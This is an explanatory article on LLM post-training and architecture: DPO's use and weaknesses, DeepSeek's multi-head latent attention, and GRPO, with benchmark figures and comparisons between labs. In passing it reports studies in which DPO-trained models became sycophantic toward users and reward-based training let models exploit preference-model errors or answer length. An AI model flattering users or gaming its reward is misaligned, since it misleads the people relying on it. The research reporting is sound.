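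Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, it collected new preferences between answers from its latest models and used mainly these for DPO. This kept the training data close to what the current model would write, which a single fixed dataset doesn't guarantee. Meta set β to 0.1 and discarded pairs whose answers were too similar in quality.

The developers excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO trained the model to make them both more and less likely, and the model sometimes stopped abruptly or repeated its last words. The developers also added a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability.

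Meta used DPO in place of reinforcement learning for Llama 3 but still trained a reward model. For each prompt, Llama 3 typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and the one the reward model scored highest became an example for supervised fine-tuning.

DPO had a smaller role in Llama 4. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company gave the model light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on difficult prompts, and finally a "lightweight" round of DPO to fix remaining problems with its answers. Meta found that too much supervised fine-tuning or DPO before reinforcement learning made the model explore less, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics.

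### Overfitting and falling probabilities

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early criticism of DPO, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They pointed out that the KL penalty becomes ineffective when one answer is always preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference implies an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal model never produces the losing answer, whatever the penalty's weight β.

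Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but they can easily look unanimous in a dataset. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three people chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time. In practice, many pairs have only one judgment, so they always look unanimous. Standard RLHF has some protection because reward models don't fit the data perfectly and so never produce infinite rewards. DPO loses that protection because it removes the reward model.

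The DeepMind team proposed a different loss called IPO, which pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here τ plays the same role as β. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5. The pair in the earlier example has a gap of 3. IPO would widen the gap to 5 and stop, while DPO would keep widening it as long as training continued.

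Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible answers and left tests on language models to future work. In one toy problem, after 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the winning answer at every penalty strength they tried. They acknowledged that stopping training early reduces this effect, and developers usually keep DPO training short. Meta, for example, used fewer steps for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

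A related weakness of both losses is that they constrain only the answers in the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where the data compare only the first two and the reference model never writes the third. A model that gives them probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% has a perfect DPO loss because it never writes the rejected second answer, but it usually writes the third, which nobody has judged. The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, but it shows that probability taken from answers in the dataset can go to answers outside it. PPO avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to the answers the model writes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model trained with IPO can also move arbitrarily far from the reference model when the data cover only some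 of the possible answers.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so −5 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though both answers have become much less likely in the first case. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the lost probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse them. This shift tended to happen when the preferred and rejected answers were similar, for instance two differently worded refusals. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers, as measured by the model's internal representations, prevented it.

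Meta's extra term for the preferred answer is another remedy. It makes DPO more like SLiC-HF, which had a similar term from the start. It also has some theoretical support. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) cites a proof that combining DPO with supervised fine-tuning protects against over-optimization, where a model exploits errors in what it has learned about people's preferences. The paper also proposes using LoRA to train several DPO models efficiently on separate parts of the data, then combining them cautiously.

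### Comparisons with PPO

In the most careful comparison of the two methods, PPO did slightly better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the same base models and preference data for both, with at most 60,908 examples per dataset. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also improved the model on some datasets where DPO did not, such as one built from the question-and-answer websites of StackExchange.

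This result is compatible with Meta's experience because the two tests were run under different conditions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* held the data fixed, which ruled out collecting new data, the main way to make up for DPO's inability to learn from new answers. Meta collected new data in every round and also cared about how much computing it took to train very large models. PPO can therefore be somewhat better with the same data, while DPO is the better choice for a developer with limited computing power and a steady supply of new preferences.

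Leading labs had less to gain from replacing PPO than most developers did. Zhao and colleagues describe PPO as requiring "niche expertise" to tune. OpenAI already had that expertise and working software, while university groups and start-ups often had neither.

### Its place in post-training in 2026

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as mathematics solutions and code that must pass tests, has since taken over much of post-training. It often uses DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a related algorithm. In openly documented models, DPO now often comes between supervised fine-tuning and this kind of reinforcement learning.

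*Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), follows that order. Its DPO stage uses delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good the better one is. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 76.0% on grade-school mathematics. Training it to imitate answers from a slightly weaker model lowered its score to 70.3%, and imitating a much weaker model lowered it to 46.4%. But training it with DPO, using the slightly weaker model's answers as preferred and the much weaker model's as rejected, raised its score to 81.5%.

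For Olmo 3, Ai2 generated 125,000 pairs in this way, using Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. It added 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged and 10,000 longer conversations. Choosing the larger model's answer automatically is much cheaper than paying people to compare answers, but it can teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high through later reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the automatic pairs, so the choice of data explains at least part of the increase.

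Another problem Geng and Lambert report from the same project is that some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The team also found that a model that outperformed another after supervised fine-tuning could end up much worse than it after DPO. Developers therefore can't count on getting the best final model by optimizing each stage separately.

DPO also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on Ai2's preference data at first made such a model less accurate. The software was still adjusting the routing to spread work evenly among the sub-networks, using settings meant for earlier stages of training. This changed the top choice of sub-network for 54% of tokens. With the adjustments switched off, the top choice changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO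 improved the model's answers without hurting its reasoning.

### What the leading labs adopted

OpenAI is the only one of the three leading labs with clearly documented use of DPO. In December 2024, 19 months after the Stanford paper, OpenAI (2024) introduced a preference fine-tuning service for customers, starting with GPT-4o, and named DPO as the method. Rogo AI, an early customer building an assistant for financial analysts, reported that accuracy on its own test rose from 75% to over 80%. Microsoft offers DPO for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

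OpenAI is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform, including DPO, according to its *Direct preference optimization* guide. The platform no longer accepts new users, but eligible existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Since the closure also affects supervised fine-tuning, it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lost confidence in DPO.

No public document shows OpenAI, Google or Anthropic using DPO to train a flagship model. Google's researchers published a close alternative to DPO and an improved loss, but neither paper mentions using either method for the company's main models.

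OpenAI adopted DPO from outside the company and offered it as a product. It had been using PPO for the same purpose, and there is no public evidence that it had a simpler method of its own before May 2023. Google had a nearly equivalent method that same month, so it probably learned little from DPO beyond a neater form of the loss. There is too little public information to tell whether Anthropic adopted DPO, or whether any of the three companies adopted it for their flagship models.

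## DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the KV cache. For each token, a layer stores one short vector, from which the model can derive the keys and values for all the layer's attention heads. DeepSeek introduced MLA in its May 2024 paper on the DeepSeek-V2 model. Several other developers of open-weight models have used it since, but no public document shows a leading lab using it.

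### Google's earlier remedies

The KV cache affects the price of serving a model as well as the length of text it can handle. A chip that generates text for 50 users at once can load each parameter once and use it for all of them. But each user's conversation needs its own cache, which the chip has to store and read separately. Once the caches fill the memory, the chip can't take on more users, even if its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50%.

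In 2019, Noam Shazeer at Google proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own query but all the heads in a layer share a single key and value per token. With 128 heads per layer, this makes the cache 128 times smaller. Google used it in PaLM in 2022. The drawback is that the heads can no longer store different information about the same token, which tends to make the model worse.

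Grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023, is a compromise that divides the query heads into groups and gives each group its own key and value. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups, so its cache is an eighth the size it would be with full multi-head attention. Grouped-query attention became the usual choice for open-weight models, so MLA had to improve on it to be worth adopting.

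### Compressing the keys and values

MLA starts from the vector $h_t$ that represents token t when it enters the attention layer. It multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to get a much shorter one, $c_t$, which has 512 entries in DeepSeek-V2:

$$c_t=W^{DKV}h_t$$

Each head i has two more matrices, which expand the short vector into that head's key and value:

$$k_{t,i}=W_i^{UK}c_t,\qquad v_{t,i}=W_i^{UV}c_t$$

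The model learns all these matrices together in pre-training, so it also learns which information about a token is worth keeping. Like LoRA, MLA uses pairs of thin matrices, but MLA's are part of the model from the start.

The software needs to cache only $c_t$. However, if it expanded the short vectors of all earlier tokens again for every new token, it would save memory at the price of an enormous amount of arithmetic. Changing the order of the multiplications avoids this:

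$$q^{T}\left(W^{UK}c\right)=\left((W^{UK})^{T}q\right)^{T}c$$

On the left, the software expands each cached vector and compares the result with the query. On the right, it transforms the query once and compares the result directly with the cached vectors.

Suppose the cached vector is (2, 1) and the expansion matrix turns any vector (a, b) into (a, b, a + b). The key is then (2, 1, 3), and its dot product with the query (1, 2, 1) is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The software can instead apply the transposed matrix to the query, which gives (1 + 1, 2 + 1) = (2, 3). The dot product of (2, 3) with the cached vector is 4 + 3, which is also 7. With 100,000 earlier tokens, the software would transform one query instead of expanding 100,000 keys.

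The same trick works for the values. Taking the weighted sum of the short vectors and expanding it once gives the same result as expanding each vector first. The layer already multiplies its queries by one matrix and its outputs by another, so a developer can merge, or "absorb" in DeepSeek's term, the key expansion matrix into the first and the value expansion matrix into the second before deployment.

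When a model generates text, MLA runs much like multi-query attention, with every head reading the same cached vector. But each head has its own expansion matrices, so it can still extract different information from that vector. During training and when the model reads a prompt, speed is usually limited by arithmetic rather than memory, so the software expands the keys and values and runs ordinary multi-head attention.

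### A separate key for position

Rotary position embeddings get in the way of this trick, because the rotation has to come after the expansion. The score for a query at position m and a key at position n becomes

$$q_m^{T}\,R_{n-m}\,W^{UK}c_n$$

where q is the query before rotation and R is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. R now stands between the query and the expansion matrix, and it is different for every distance. No single merged matrix works for all the earlier tokens, so the software would have to go back to expanding their keys one by one.

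DeepSeek's solution was to leave the compressed part unrotated and carry position separately. The model computes an extra key of 64 entries directly from $h_t$, rotates it, and shares it among all the heads. Each head has a matching rotated query, and the layer adds the two dot products:

$$\frac{q^{C}\cdot k^{C}+q^{R}\cdot k^{R}}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

The part marked C comes from the compressed vector and the part marked R from the rotary key. The model has to cache only the compressed vector and the rotary key, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives the full equations. MLA also compresses the queries, which saves memory during training but does not affect the cache.

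### The size of the cache

DeepSeek-V2 has 60 layers, each with 128 heads of 128 entries. Full multi-head attention would store a key and a value for every head, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576. At two bytes per number, a text of 131,072 tokens would need the following amounts of memory:

| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
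|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention | 32,768 | 515 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 32 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 576 | 9 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 4 GB |

With full attention, a single request would take up the memory of more than six H100 chips. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports a 57-fold compression for DeepSeek-V3 relative to full attention. But few developers would have built a model with 128 heads and full attention in 2024, so grouped-query attention is a more useful baseline. Compared with that, the compression is 3.6-fold.

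Comparisons between whole models can make the gain look larger. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give V3's cache as about 70 KB per token, against 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Qwen and Llama models both use grouped-query attention with 8 groups, so V3's cache per layer is again smaller by a factor of 3.6. The rest of the difference comes from the number of layers, which is 80 in Qwen, 126 in Llama and 61 in V3.

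DeepSeek's best-known figure for V2 is that its cache was 93.3% smaller than that of DeepSeek 67B, the company's previous large model. *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]*, a video explainer, tries to reconstruct this figure using full multi-head attention as the baseline. DeepSeek's later publications suggest a different calculation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts that model's cache at 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than the first DeepSeek generation's, which must therefore have been about 389,000 bytes. At 16 bits per number, V2 needs 60 × 576 × 2 = 69,120 bytes, which is 82% less. To reach 93.3%, DeepSeek must also have stored each number in about 6 bits. A developer could do that with grouped-query attention too, so only the 82% reflects the model's design, and part of that comes from having fewer layers.

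### Quality and speed

Raschka summarizes the V2 paper's experiments, in which grouped-query attention did worse than full multi-head attention and MLA did as well or better. This was DeepSeek's strongest argument for the design, since developers using Google's methods had to give up some quality for a smaller cache.

The result is also strange, because MLA restricts what the keys and values can contain. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) suggests that the improvement may have come from the separate rotary key, but notes that DeepSeek reported no experiment isolating its effect. With the extra key, each attention score also depends on 192 entries instead of 128, which may have helped.

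Zhipu, a Chinese developer, got a less favourable result when it tested MLA for its flagship model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that MLA with 576 numbers per token and layer couldn't match grouped-query attention with 2,048. MLA scored 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 33.5 against 38.5 on the HumanEval programming test. Zhipu trained its models with Muon, a recent algorithm for updating parameters, which at first treated all the heads' expansion matrices as one. When the developers split these matrices so that each head could change at its own rate, MLA's scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. They concluded that MLA now matched grouped-query attention, although it still scored slightly lower on both tests. MLA's quality therefore depends on how a developer trains the model, and another lab might have dropped it after results like Zhipu's first ones.

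DeepSeek also reported that V2 could generate text at up to 5.76 times the rate of DeepSeek 67B. Much of the speedup came from V2's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 21 billion of the model's 236 billion parameters for each token, whereas the older model used all 67 billion. *MLAfication* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of MLA by converting existing models from grouped-query attention. At 16-bit precision, the converted models generated between 1.03 and 1.55 times as many tokens per second. That is a useful saving for a company with a large computing bill, but far less than one might expect from the reduction in memory.

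MLA needs more arithmetic than grouped-query attention. In MLA's compressed form, each head computes a dot product of 576 entries for every earlier token, compared with 128 under grouped-query attention. The extra arithmetic adds little time as long as the chip would otherwise be waiting for data. With the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a formula in *GQLA* (2026) gives about 242 operations for each byte that MLA loads from the cache, and 16 for grouped-query attention. The H100's limit is roughly 300 operations per byte, so MLA uses nearly all of the chip's capacity without exceeding it. Zhipu's developers believe that DeepSeek chose the number of heads to suit its H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For other hardware, Zhipu's developers cut the number of heads by a third and made each head wider.

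MLA can also lose its memory advantage when a developer divides a model's heads among several chips. All the heads need the same vector, so every chip keeps a full copy, whereas under grouped-query attention each chip stores only the keys and values that its own heads use. *GQLA* compares MLA with a grouped version of the same attention layer. MLA needs 1,152 bytes per token and layer on each chip, whether the heads are divided among four chips or eight. The grouped version needs 1,280 bytes per chip with four chips but only 640 with eight. A developer can avoid the problem by giving each chip different users instead of different heads, but a lab whose software already divides the heads would have to rebuild that software.

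Software was another obstacle. More than a year and a half after the V2 paper, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculated that V3's cache is 2.7 to 4.7 times smaller than those of comparable models with grouped-query attention. The researchers couldn't demonstrate the benefit in practice because of problems with the MLA implementation they were using.

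### Adoption by other open-weight developers

*KV-LTM* (2026), which draws on published configuration files, lists MiniCPM3-4B, a small Chinese model, as using MLA. It lists Moonshot's Kimi Linear as combining MLA with layers whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. Only the MLA layers in Kimi Linear have a cache that grows with each token.

Zhipu's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 is the best-documented case, since its developers explain why they chose MLA and what they had to change. They also adopted DeepSeek's next attention design, a form of sparse attention. The French developer Mistral appears to have done something similar. Raschka's online gallery of model architectures lists Mistral Large 4 and several Chinese models, including later versions of GLM-5, as selecting the most relevant tokens and reusing that selection in more than one layer. This suggests interest in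 DeepSeek's general approach, but it doesn't by itself establish that Mistral Large 4 uses MLA.

### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek kept MLA for V3 and R1 and later built on it with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the only architectural change from the last version of V3.1 to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A lightweight scoring network, which DeepSeek calls a lightning indexer, estimates how relevant each earlier token is, and the main attention then uses only the highest-scoring ones. Because all the heads share MLA's cached vectors, the indexer can make one selection for all of them. This reduces computation but not memory use, since the model still has to keep every token's vector in case the indexer selects it later. Zhipu estimates that the method reduces attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

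In 2026, DeepSeek replaced MLA with a different compression design in DeepSeek-V4. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that MLA makes each token's cache entry smaller, while V4 also reduces the number of entries. Some of V4's layers merge small groups of tokens and then select the most relevant groups. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of these entries. All the layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because the model usually needs those in detail.

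V4 keeps the idea of a compressed entry shared by all the heads, but uses the same entry as both key and value. Rotating the key to encode its position therefore rotates the value too, which would make the output depend on each token's absolute position. DeepSeek corrects this by rotating the output backwards according to the current token's position, so that only the distance between the current token and each token it attends to matters.

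For a million-token text, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the larger V4 model's cache at 10% of the size of V3.2's and about 2% of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need. Raschka warns against concluding that the new design is simply better than MLA. DeepSeek published no experiment that separates the new design's effect from that of V4's other changes, and merging tokens discards details that MLA keeps.

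DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, reduced the cache to the 890 bytes per token mentioned above by sharing entries across several layers and storing them at 4-bit precision. MLA was therefore DeepSeek's main attention design for about two years. Any leading lab that studied it may also have moved to another design by now.

DeepSeek has also drawn on work from frontier developers. Its V4 model adds a learned constant to the denominator of the attention softmax, so that a head can give every token little weight when none is relevant. DeepSeek credits this partly to OpenAI's 2025 work.

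### What the leading labs have disclosed

The most informative statement from a leading lab is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in January 2025. He described DeepSeek-V3 as the product of "genuine and impressive innovations" and called its management of the KV cache particularly innovative. He was almost certainly referring to MLA, although DeepSeek had published the method eight months earlier with V2. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had definitely noticed V3 when it came out.

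Amodei predicted in the essay that both US and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, but only "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". He also expected US companies to achieve similar cost reductions through their own progress rather than by copying DeepSeek. As evidence, he wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to get more from the same computing power, most of them worth a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and a few a factor of 10.

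Amodei's essay is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership knew about MLA by January 2025 and thought well of it, but weak evidence about what Anthropic had before or did afterwards. His praise could suggest that Anthropic had nothing like MLA, since it would be odd to call a technique particularly innovative if one's own company already used it. But he was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, and needed to show both that DeepSeek was a serious competitor and that it had not overtaken the US labs. Praising its engineers while leaving open whether US labs had already developed something similar served both purposes.

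OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, used grouped-query attention. By then MLA had been public for 15 months and famous for seven, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about it and chose not to use it. It may have had reasons that don't apply to its flagship models. Raschka reports a view among colleagues that grouped-query attention works well for models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model is only slightly above that size. Grouped-query attention is also easier for outside users to run, which matters more for a model they download. And a company that wants to protect its best designs wouldn't put them in a model anyone can inspect. The choice shows that OpenAI didn't consider MLA essential in every model, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.

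Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, from April 2026, also use grouped-query attention or its multi-query form. The two smallest further shrink the cache by reusing keys and values across layers. In the smallest, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own, which saves 2.7 GB on a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek used the same technique in V4.1-Flash five months later, though neither company invented it. Like the gpt-oss models, the Gemma 4 models are too small to reveal much about a flagship such as Gemini.

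The idea behind MLA is simple enough that another lab could have found it independently. Ege Erdil made this point about DeepSeek's architectural improvements in January 2025 in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' own views. He thought the improvements looked obvious in retrospect, but that finding them had taken good research taste and an understanding of the transformer's weaknesses. The published record supports his view that finding them took skill. Google had been working on the size of the cache since 2019, and four years later its main published improvement was still a way of sharing keys and values among heads. But a lab with a better method would have had a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, because the method would have made long conversations cheaper to serve than a competitor's.

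It is unknown whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google adopted MLA. Google had near-equivalents in multi-query and grouped-query attention before DeepSeek published MLA, and OpenAI used grouped-query attention in its open-weight models more than a year later. All documented adopters are developers outside the leading group.

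## DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a version of PPO without a value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average. DeepSeek published the method in February 2024 and used it to train DeepSeek-R1, which came out a year later. Many developers of open-weight models have adopted GRPO. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't disclosed which algorithm they use for reinforcement learning.

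### What the value function does and costs

To calculate the advantage, PPO needs the value function, which predicts the final reward from the question and the answer so far. In the simplest version of the calculation, the advantage is the reward minus this prediction. If the prediction is 0.4 and the answer is correct, for a reward of 1, the advantage is 0.6. If the question were so easy that the value function predicted 0.95, the same correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.05 and would barely change the model. Subtracting a baseline like this makes the updates less noisy, because they depend less on which questions happen to be easy.

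*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that the value function is typically about as large as the model being trained. The value function is trained alongside the model, so its gradients and optimizer averages also take up memory. Training it is also difficult because the reward usually arrives only after the last token, and the value function must learn from that one number how promising a partial solution is at every token.

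### How GRPO works

GRPO gets its baseline from the model's other answers to the same question. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to each question.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each answer a score.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The result becomes the advantage of every token in that answer, and the software updates the model with PPO's clipped formula and a KL penalty.

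For answer i with score $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The quantity to maximize is the average, over questions and groups of answers, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer i, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for its token t. The penalty for each token is

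$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

where π and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give the token. The penalty is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If the current model considers a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.19. OpenAI's version of RLHF subtracted its penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it separate, so that it doesn't complicate the calculation of the advantage.

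Suppose the model writes 8 answers to a mathematics problem, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and 3 are correct. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. The tokens made more likely include those in any mistaken steps that didn't affect the result.

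If all 8 answers are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the question, though the KL penalty may still pull it towards the reference model. Questions are therefore useful only if the model sometimes gets them right and sometimes gets them wrong.

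GRPO saves memory but has to generate many answers to each question. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question, so a single pass through its roughly 144,000 training questions would take about 9.2 million answers.

### The DeepSeekMath results

DeepSeek tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters that it had already trained on mathematical text and worked solutions. Its scores rose on all four of these tests:

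| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The reinforcement learning used only questions related to the first two tests, so the gains on the Chinese tests suggest that the improvement carried over to other problems. On MATH, the final model came close to GPT-4's score of 52.9%.

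The model gained most of its ability in mathematics before GRPO. The coding model that DeepSeek started from scored 12.5% on MATH. Training on mathematical web pages and other text raised this to 36.2%. Training on worked solutions then raised it to 46.8%, and GRPO added another 5 percentage points.

To see how GRPO had improved the model, Shao and colleagues also had it answer each question several times. After GRPO, the majority answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not increase. The model had apparently become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without learning to solve new ones. The researchers thought this might be because they had used only questions from the previous training stage and a simple way of sampling answers.

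On a smaller model, GRPO did better than repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, a method that ignores the wrong ones. Scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the final answer. The paper shows that GRPO works and uses less memory than PPO, but DeepSeek reported no direct comparison of how well the two methods learn.

### Its role in DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became famous through R1. Mohanty (2025) explains in *The DeepSeek Series* that DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the pre-trained V3 model, with no example answers. Simple rules determined the rewards by checking whether the answer was correct, for instance by running code against tests, and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero learned to write long solutions and check its own work, but its text was sometimes jumbled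 or mixed several languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

Rule-based rewards increase GRPO's memory savings. PPO for RLHF uses four networks, and GRPO with a reward model uses three. Replacing the reward model with rules leaves two, the model in training and the reference model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, also removed the KL penalty, so they no longer needed the reference model. The penalty mainly guards against answers that a reward model scores too highly, which is not a concern when a rule checks the final answer.

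It is hard to tell how much of R1's success was due to GRPO. Two open projects that copied R1-Zero's approach, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used PPO instead, and their models' answers also grew longer during training. R1 also started from an unusually strong model. Liu and colleagues found that before any reinforcement learning, the pre-trained V3 wrote phrases like "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work.

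Open replications can also exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested a small Qwen mathematics model that averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks with the bare question, but only 7.9% with R1's prompt format. Reinforcement learning raised the average to around 40% in either case. Testing only with R1's format would have shown a gain of more than 30 points, most of which was the model recovering an ability that the prompt had disrupted.

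### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

The central idea of GRPO, using a model's other answers as the baseline, was several years old. It builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward minus some baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, sampled several solutions to each problem and used the others as the baseline for each one. They were training a network to plan short routes between 20 cities. For k answers, the update is the average of

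$$\left(r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

In the example with 3 correct answers out of 8, each correct answer is compared with the average score of the other seven, which is 2/7, so its advantage is 5/7, or 0.71. A wrong answer's advantage is −3/7, or −0.43. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would give 0.625 and −0.375, which are exactly seven-eighths as large. For any group, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, which a change in the learning rate can cancel out.

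In their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), Kool and colleagues credit this baseline to a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende, who were both at Google DeepMind. DeepSeekMath cites neither group, so DeepSeek may have come up with the idea independently.

Researchers at Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, applied the leave-one-out baseline to RLHF in the same month that DeepSeek published GRPO. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO was designed for systems that start from random behaviour, where a single bad update can ruin training. A pre-trained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so it doesn't need as much protection. In their experiments, PPO's clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing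 it slightly improved the results. (It had no effect at all in DeepSeekMath's setup, where the model had only one update per batch of answers and the ratio ρ was therefore always 1.)

Their method, which they called RLOO, did much better than PPO when GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers. It sampled four answers to each prompt:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
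|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The PPO baseline was probably weak, at least on dialogue. The Llama model trained with PPO averaged only 16.5 tokens per answer, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests something went wrong in training. The results are better evidence that the simpler method works than that it far outperforms well-tuned PPO.

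GRPO was a modest algorithmic advance. DeepSeek combined a known baseline with PPO's clipped update, divided each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, and moved the KL penalty out of the reward. DeepSeek's larger contribution was to show that this simple method could train language models to reason, first a model with 7 billion parameters and then R1, with 671 billion.

### Length bias and difficulty bias

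Liu and colleagues found two flaws in GRPO's formula, one of which comes from dividing by the length of each answer. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, each have an advantage of −0.77. Each token gets a penalty of 0.0077 in the short answer and 0.00077 in the long one. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the formula favours short ones.

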